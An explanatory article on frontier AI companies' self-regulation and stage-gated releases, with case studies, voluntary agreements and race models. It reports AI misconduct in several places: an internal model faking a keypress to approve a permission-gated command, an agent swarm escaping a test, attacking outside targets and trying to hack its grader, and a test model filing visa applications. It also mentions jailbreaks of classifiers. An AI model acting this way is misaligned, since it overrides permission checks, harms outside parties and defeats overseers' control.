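# Industry self-regulation of frontier AI: the case for and against company-agreed stage-gating of deployment

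## What stage-gating and self-regulation mean

Industry self-regulation means that the firms in an industry write, apply and enforce their own rules. In artificial intelligence, proposals for it mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies test new models before selling access to them, and they publish policies on what they will do if a test finds a dangerous ability. The dispute is over whether they could agree among themselves to widen a model's use only after it passes set tests, and whether such an agreement would reduce the risk of serious harm.

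Supporters argue that a company that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors, and that developers understand their systems better than most officials do. Critics expect weak enforcement, tests that become a formality, rules that favor the leading companies, and conflicts with competition law. Both sides use the same few terms, often loosely.

### The parts of a stage gate

Staged release means making a model available to successively wider groups. The developer's own staff usually come first, then selected partners, then the public through a hosted service. Some developers also let anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The intervals between stages allow time to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that this work takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

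A stage gate is a condition that a model must meet before the next stage, so a waiting period alone is not a gate. A gate has four parts. The criterion is what has to be true, for example that testers cannot get working attack code out of the model. The evidence is what is supposed to show this, such as test scores, reports from early users, and attempts by hired experts to break the safeguards. A decision-maker judges whether the evidence meets the criterion. The consequence of failure might be a delay, a release to a smaller group, or more work on the safeguards. The decision-maker can always find that the model passed if there is no criterion, and failure has no effect on the release if no consequence is attached to it.

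The company can supply all four parts, or outsiders can supply some of them. Evidence might come from an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the developer's staff and systems. Outsiders can also make part of the decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors would not have to fear losing their access after an unflattering finding.

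Pacing differs from stage-gating because it limits how fast capabilities advance. Under a release gate, a company may train its next model as quickly as it likes, but the model must stay at its present stage until it passes. A pause stops training or release altogether, for a fixed time or until something changes, and failing a gate can trigger one. A transparency duty requires a company to publish its findings but leaves the release decision with the company. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company could conclude in a published report that the risk is unacceptably high and still justify going ahead. Williams and Freund raise this concern in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

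### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most existing gates for frontier models are part of safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have since adopted something similar. The main mechanism in these frameworks is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

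OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board provides oversight. The framework therefore has all four parts of a gate, all within one company. The criterion is a weak point because people can disagree for a long time about what counts as sufficient.

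Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026 by dropping a commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The commitment had included an escape clause in case rivals did not do the same. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds such as the ability to significantly help people with undergraduate science training make chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. For each threshold, it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which is to make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

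### From one firm's policy to law

Self-regulation covers several arrangements, which differ in who writes the rule and who can do something about a breach.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who can act on a breach | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's own policy | The firm | The firm; critics, by complaint | A written standard to compare with conduct |
| Similar policies without agreement | Each firm separately | As above | Some convergence, which any firm can leave without breaking its word to another |
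| Agreed norm | The firms together | The other firms, by protest or by withdrawing too | A mutual promise, so that each firm has some ground to expect restraint from the rest |
| Code run by an industry body | The body | The body, through inspection, fines or expulsion | A decision-maker outside the firm |
| Co-regulation | The body or a public authority | The body, and the authority that can overrule it | A check on the body itself |
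| Law | Legislature or regulator | Regulators and courts | Coverage of firms that never agreed to anything |

The safety frameworks belong in the first two rows. Many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, so the frameworks are similar, but the companies have not promised each other anything. Some clauses lean toward the third row because they make a company's conduct depend on what its rivals do, though the rivals have promised nothing in return. Anthropic has adopted commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise.

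Legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on the companies' frameworks in writing their own rules for frontier AI, as Williams and Freund point out. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements, and kept its older framework for practices that go beyond those requirements.

### GPT-2 in 2019

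OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at staged release of a language model. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write fairly coherent paragraphs on most common subjects. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release a much smaller version and withhold the full model, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that it was unsure of it. The phrase "staged release" came only in May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its stance on withholding and began to publish larger versions step by step. It released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

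The criterion was a list of considerations that OpenAI did not score. For the May release, they included how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others would replicate the model, how people had used it so far, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. The evidence was better than the criterion, since four research institutions studied the model under partnership agreements, but the results that OpenAI reported in November were mixed. Readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed likely to change little. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for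 a detector used alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

OpenAI made the decisions throughout, and failure would have meant further delay. In August it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan. OpenAI may well have been sincere, but it never said which finding would be enough, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether release depended on the evidence or followed a schedule.

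Other groups also withheld large models, without any agreement to do so. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds language models, decided not to release the large version of its model, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially kept the large versions of its text generator private. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model, but larger models were out by November.

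### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in 2026

The second case involved a model that could do much more damage. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had used to find thousands of serious and previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because attackers could use the same ability, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and patch their flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it could release models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that detected and blocked the most dangerous outputs.

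Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card, the document of test results that accompanied the model, that this restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is Anthropic's safety framework, and its February revision had removed the references to cyber operations. Anthropic therefore improvised the most conspicuous release gate of the year, although it already had one of the most elaborate written frameworks in the industry.

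On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the robust safeguards needed for general release. One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since April.

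Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In an outside bug bounty, more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour), but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. Claude Mythos 5, a version with the hacking safeguards lifted, went only to the Glasswing partners.

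There was a good deal of evidence here, some of it from outsiders, but the criterion was again the weak part. In April Anthropic had asked for safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, and in June it judged that it had them. It had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have become strong enough in the last week. Without a measurable standard published in advance, outsiders can't check whether the safeguards improved enough or the company accepted weaker ones.

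On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It also objected that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access resumed the next day.

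### Internal use and the release of weights

The public sees only the later stages of deployment. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A model used internally might tamper with its developer's systems or, in an example from Anthropic's risk assessment, alter the results of safety research. Anthropic therefore gated internal use for the first time. It kept the model away from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of tests, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leadership reviewed the findings before lifting the block.

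This gate was better defined than the one for either public release, with a named test period, a recommendation and a clear consequence. But Anthropic found afterwards that the worst behaviour had appeared only during monitored internal use, partly because the tests had too few of the long tasks in which rare behaviour shows up. Monitoring caught one earlier version writing a script that faked a keypress to approve a command it needed permission to run. A gate on public release alone would have come weeks too late for this kind of risk.

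The release of weights is at the other end, and it is the only stage a developer cannot reverse. A hosted model stays on the company's servers, so the company can cut off access. The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was logging requests to Fable 5 once a minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening. Nobody can withdraw weights that strangers have copied, and anyone with a copy can also run the model without the classifiers. Weights can also get out before the developer plans to release them. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and meant to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. OpenAI published weights at each step of the GPT-2 release, so it could only withhold the next size up.

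### What an agreement would have changed

Both companies chose their own criteria and judged their own evidence. An agreement in 2019 might have kept the larger models back somewhat longer, but the delay would probably have prevented little misuse, since no strong evidence of misuse turned up. OpenAI also said it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation about an unreleased system, a problem that an agreement would have eased.

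A shared gate would have been more useful in 2026. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's own restraint gave defenders time to patch only until another company caught up. A shared gate would have extended that time, at least among the companies that signed, and would have required someone to write down the criterion for release before a product was ready. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft part of such a criterion, a common scale that scores jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, over how many tasks, how easily an attacker can use them and how easily others can find them. If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic and the government would at least have had common terms for their dispute over the Amazon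 report, though the scale does not settle who decides whether a model may be released.

An agreement could also have required less than Anthropic did on its own. Companies that negotiate a common minimum tend to start from what they have already written down, and in April 2026 Anthropic's list of thresholds did not include hacking.

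## What the leading companies have agreed so far

Since 2023 the leading developers have signed three sets of joint commitments and founded one industry body. Only the Seoul commitments of 2024 make a release depend on a result, and each company decides what that result must be. The newest agreement, which six American companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, is firmer about outside evidence but puts no condition on release. Shortly before the signing, the heads of several of these companies said the whole industry should slow down.

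### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The commitment closest to a gate was to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. The commitments set no result that a model had to reach, so a company could find something alarming, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise. The companies also agreed to consider the security risks before releasing model weights, but they could still release the weights whatever they found.

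These commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies meant them to last until regulations covered much the same issues. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models since, so the commitments arguably remain in force, at least formally.

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can give a company better evidence for a release decision, because it can test its own model for weaknesses found in a rival's. But the members have not given the Forum power to inspect them, fine them or delay a release.

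The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went much further. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France and Samsung of South Korea, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

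Unlike the other agreements, this one attaches a consequence to its criterion. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can move a threshold if it dislikes a result. Each company also judges its own models against the thresholds, and has to take outside evaluations into account only "as appropriate". In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed pledges from more than 16 companies to follow safety plans of this kind, but also wanted governments to enforce the transparency of the plans.

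Anthropic has since moved away from the Seoul wording. Its loosened policy, which Williams and Freund criticise, is hard to reconcile with a promise not to deploy at all.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the discussion had moved from single releases to the speed of the whole field. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about automating AI research. The leading companies think they could be close to doing this, and the signatories saw a real risk that progress would then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that industry and government might need to buy time, but that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools"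 for pacing automated AI development.

The employees asked the government, rather than their employers, for the means to slow down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of the signatories were senior, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

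On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become good at helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over the entire internet.

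He saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, for example from the research organisation METR. They verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.
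2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

A company can take only the first of the three steps on its own. Anthropic committed to that step immediately, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of other companies. The second step needs agreement among competitors, and Amodei thinks parts of it also need government support because of competition law. The third step is for states to take.

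Amodei uses "pacing" to mean more than a limit on speed. He says it means making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this, not halting training or technical progress. That is close to a stage gate, with "adequate" as the criterion. But the evaluators he describes have no veto over a release. They supply evidence and make it harder for a company to hide a breach, so he regards them as the key to verifying any later promise about pace. Companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody outside that rival can see what it is training.

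Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed the call by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, the same day. According to *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Musk wrote that Amodei was right but did not commit his company to anything.

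Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had publicly taken a more limited position. In a comment that appears with the employee statement, Stephanie Chan lists him among the AI leaders who have publicly supported the ability to slow down. A company can support having that ability without seeing a reason to use it yet.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but none of its four main commitments concerns pace. President Trump published the accord on 29 September, after a meeting with the companies' leaders. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the title does not limit the accord to some future system.

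Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. No company from outside the United States signed, whereas a Chinese developer had joined the Seoul commitments.

The text, much of which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces, starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company then promises four layers of controls and audits:

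1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
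4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer is broader than a release gate because it also covers training. The clause about hacking is new, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had gone beyond their test environments. The clause covers something that Anthropic's own list of thresholds had left out in April, so a joint agreement is not always limited to what the companies have already written down.

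The third layer, the audit, should worry supporters of stage gates because the auditor does not have to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor can truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. The company also chooses the auditor.

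None of the four layers requires a company to hold a release until it has a result. The duty to fix problems, in the second and fourth layers, comes closest, and the companies also promise to have processes for resolving issues promptly. But a company can keep a model in use while it works on a problem, and the accord lets the company decide when the problem is fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as the models improve. This is the only part of the accord that takes more than one company to carry out. The meetings could lead to a common criterion for release, but the accord sets up no body to write or apply one. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be such a body.

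The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, but say they are committed to the steps either way. Those involved seem to disagree about how much they have done. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026), and Amodei used the same words. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) judges that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished.

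Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had already promised them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the reporters he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university, thought the accord balanced regulation with the room companies need to innovate, including in safety.

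The clearest act of restraint that week was a decision OpenAI made on its own. Rugaber and colleagues report that it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said on television the next day. The accord would not have required OpenAI to halt the rollout or to forgo training a model.

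The companies and the government have a second voluntary framework, under which federal officials review frontier models. It supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. On 9 September, a coalition of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The review process was confidential then, so the public could not tell whether it had a criterion or what happened after a bad result.

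### What the signatories have done since

The accord named nobody to oversee it. A few days after the signing, Trump announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and another official is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

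That week the task force's leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The accord gives the task force no power to overrule a company, so the arrangement falls short of co-regulation. The government has other ways to interrupt a release, as it showed in June when it restricted Fable 5, but the accord does not link a failed audit to any such restriction.

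On 3 December the task force met the six companies and they agreed on the first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee.

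Unlike the September text, these dates give outsiders something to check, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because the auditors may arrive a month before the company has written the standards they would audit against.

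The January standards are the best opportunity so far to turn the accord into a gate on deployment. A company could commit in them not to release a model if a given control fails. But no company is obliged to do so, and because the standards are internal, they may differ across the six companies.

Anthropic has carried out the first step of its chief executive's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The similarity is only partial, because the accord requires an outside assessment of the controls, and a company could meet that requirement with an occasional audit that gives assessors much less access than an employee has.

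Amodei's November essay relies more on law than the September essay did. In September, the second step was for companies to coordinate, with government support for the legally difficult parts. In November, Amodei described that step as governments and industry working together, and he outlined legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over all the work of building their successors, and it would provide for pacing the frontier.

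He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has voluntarily taken some first steps towards the framework and hopes to formalise them over time, but they bind only Anthropic.

Amodei also described how a practice can spread without any agreement. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise on embedded evaluators could be an example of such copying, though alarm over its own agents' attack on Hugging Face is at least as likely an explanation. Practices that attract staff and customers spread most easily this way. Delaying a profitable product, which a gate sometimes requires, is harder to spread.

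All the arrangements in the table provide for some evidence about a model or its safeguards, but only the Seoul commitments require a bad result to stop a release.

| Instrument | Criterion | Evidence | Decision-maker | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | None | Tests by staff and outside experts before release | The company | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | None | Information that members share | Each member | None |
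| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risk stays below thresholds that the company sets | The company's assessments, with outside evaluations "as appropriate" | The company | No development or deployment |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Controls work as the company intends | Reports from an internal team and an external auditor | The company, under a board committee | The company fixes the problem; release can go ahead |
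| Embedded evaluators, begun by Anthropic and promised by OpenAI | None for release | Continuing outside access, including to training | The company | Evaluators report incidents; release can go ahead |

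## The argument that competition makes lone caution costly

The companies that called for a slowdown in 2026 gave much the same reason for not starting one alone. They said a company that holds back while its rivals continue will fall behind. The case for agreed release gates builds on that reason.

1. Delaying a model costs a company position, in customers, revenue, staff or technical lead.
2. Each company would accept the delay if its main rivals accepted it too.
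3. Few enough companies matter that an agreement among them would cover most of the risk.
4. Gates that the companies agree on will therefore be stricter, and last longer, than gates that each company sets alone.

If the first premise is false, nobody needs an agreement. If the second or third is false, an agreement will not work.

### How a race erodes safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Companies usually make their products safe because customers prefer safe products, courts make sellers pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A large enough disaster would also cost more than the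 company could pay, and liability beyond that point does not add to the deterrent.

If companies are racing and first place is worth more than second, a company that cuts back on safety work improves its expected rank and lowers everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised minimum standards to a tolerable level. That explanation supports legislation at least as much as it supports self-regulation.

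The paper also qualifies the first premise, because a company that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes with customers, and wait for clearer rules. Some research finds that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. The paper therefore presents its analysis as covering pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

### A mathematical model of the race

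*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

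In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its own by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). No team wants to move from that level, and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

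Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
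| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The comparisons are useful, but they are not forecasts, since nobody knows μ or e for real companies. Less enmity lowers the risk. Having fewer teams does too, except in some cases where capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In this model, every team loses everything in a disaster, yet teams still cut their precautions. A company's sincere fear of disaster therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be careful. The paper suggests that, with enough coordination, the teams could agree to move away from this outcome.

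Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous mainly because a leader that sees a close second has more reason to hurry. Under an agreement, companies need to know whether their rivals are keeping to their gates, but they may be safer not knowing how close those rivals are in capability. An outside evaluator could report on compliance and keep capabilities confidential, although public benchmark scores already reveal a lot about them.

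### A worked example with two firms

The race in that model has one winner and happens once, but real companies release AI models every few months and can respond to what the others did last time. Suppose two firms each decide whether to gate a new AI model, holding it until it passes a set of tests, or to rush it out. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B gates | Firm B rushes |
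|---|---|---|
| **Firm A gates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B gates its deployment, company A gets a payoff of 3 by gating and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by gating and 1 by rushing. Rushing is better for A either way, and the same is true of B, so both rush and get 1, when each would have got 3 if both had gated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because A does better by rushing even if it is certain that B will gate.

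Repetition can solve it. Suppose each firm gates until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one point that arrives a round later. A firm that always gates gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Gating is at least as good when

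3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the other firm takes three rounds to detect the cheating, the cheater collects 5 three times. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ has to be at least about 0.79.

A firm that values next year's profit at 80% of this year's and releases a model every quarter has a δ of about 0.95 per round, so ordinary impatience would not lead it to break the agreement at either threshold.

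However, the punishment in this example is that both firms rush, which is what they had agreed to avoid, and some of the harm falls on the public. If a firm misreads a rival's release even once, the caution could also end for good. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness helps with such errors, and that it may be hard to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement.

If the payoff for rushing alone falls from 5 to 2 and the other numbers stay the same, a firm that expects its rival to gate prefers to gate, because 3 is more than 2. A firm that expects its rival to rush still prefers to rush. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If p is the probability that the rival gates, gating is worth 3p and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so gating is better whenever p is above one half. Slightly better than even confidence in each other is then enough for both firms to gate without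 threats, and a public promise or an outside evaluator might supply that confidence.

Askell and colleagues list five changes that make cooperation more likely, and each matches a number in this example. Companies can trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from joint caution (the 3), lose less from lone caution (the 0), gain less from exploiting a cautious rival (the 5), or expect a worse result if everyone rushes (the 1). Much of the dispute about whether AI companies need an agreement is about whether the gain from rushing alone is closer to 5 or to 2.

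### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some safety frameworks already make a company's caution conditional on its competitors' behaviour. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, attributes the change in approach to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company also writes that "we cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the standards it recommends for the whole industry.

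The worked example gives some support for this. A firm that gates regardless of what its rival does gets 0 if the rival rushes, and it gives the rival no reason to gate. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise because of a prediction about its rivals, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

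The revision probably also made a future agreement harder to reach, because it lowered p. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any lab's safety promises. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but rivals cannot rely on that as they could on a promise to pause.

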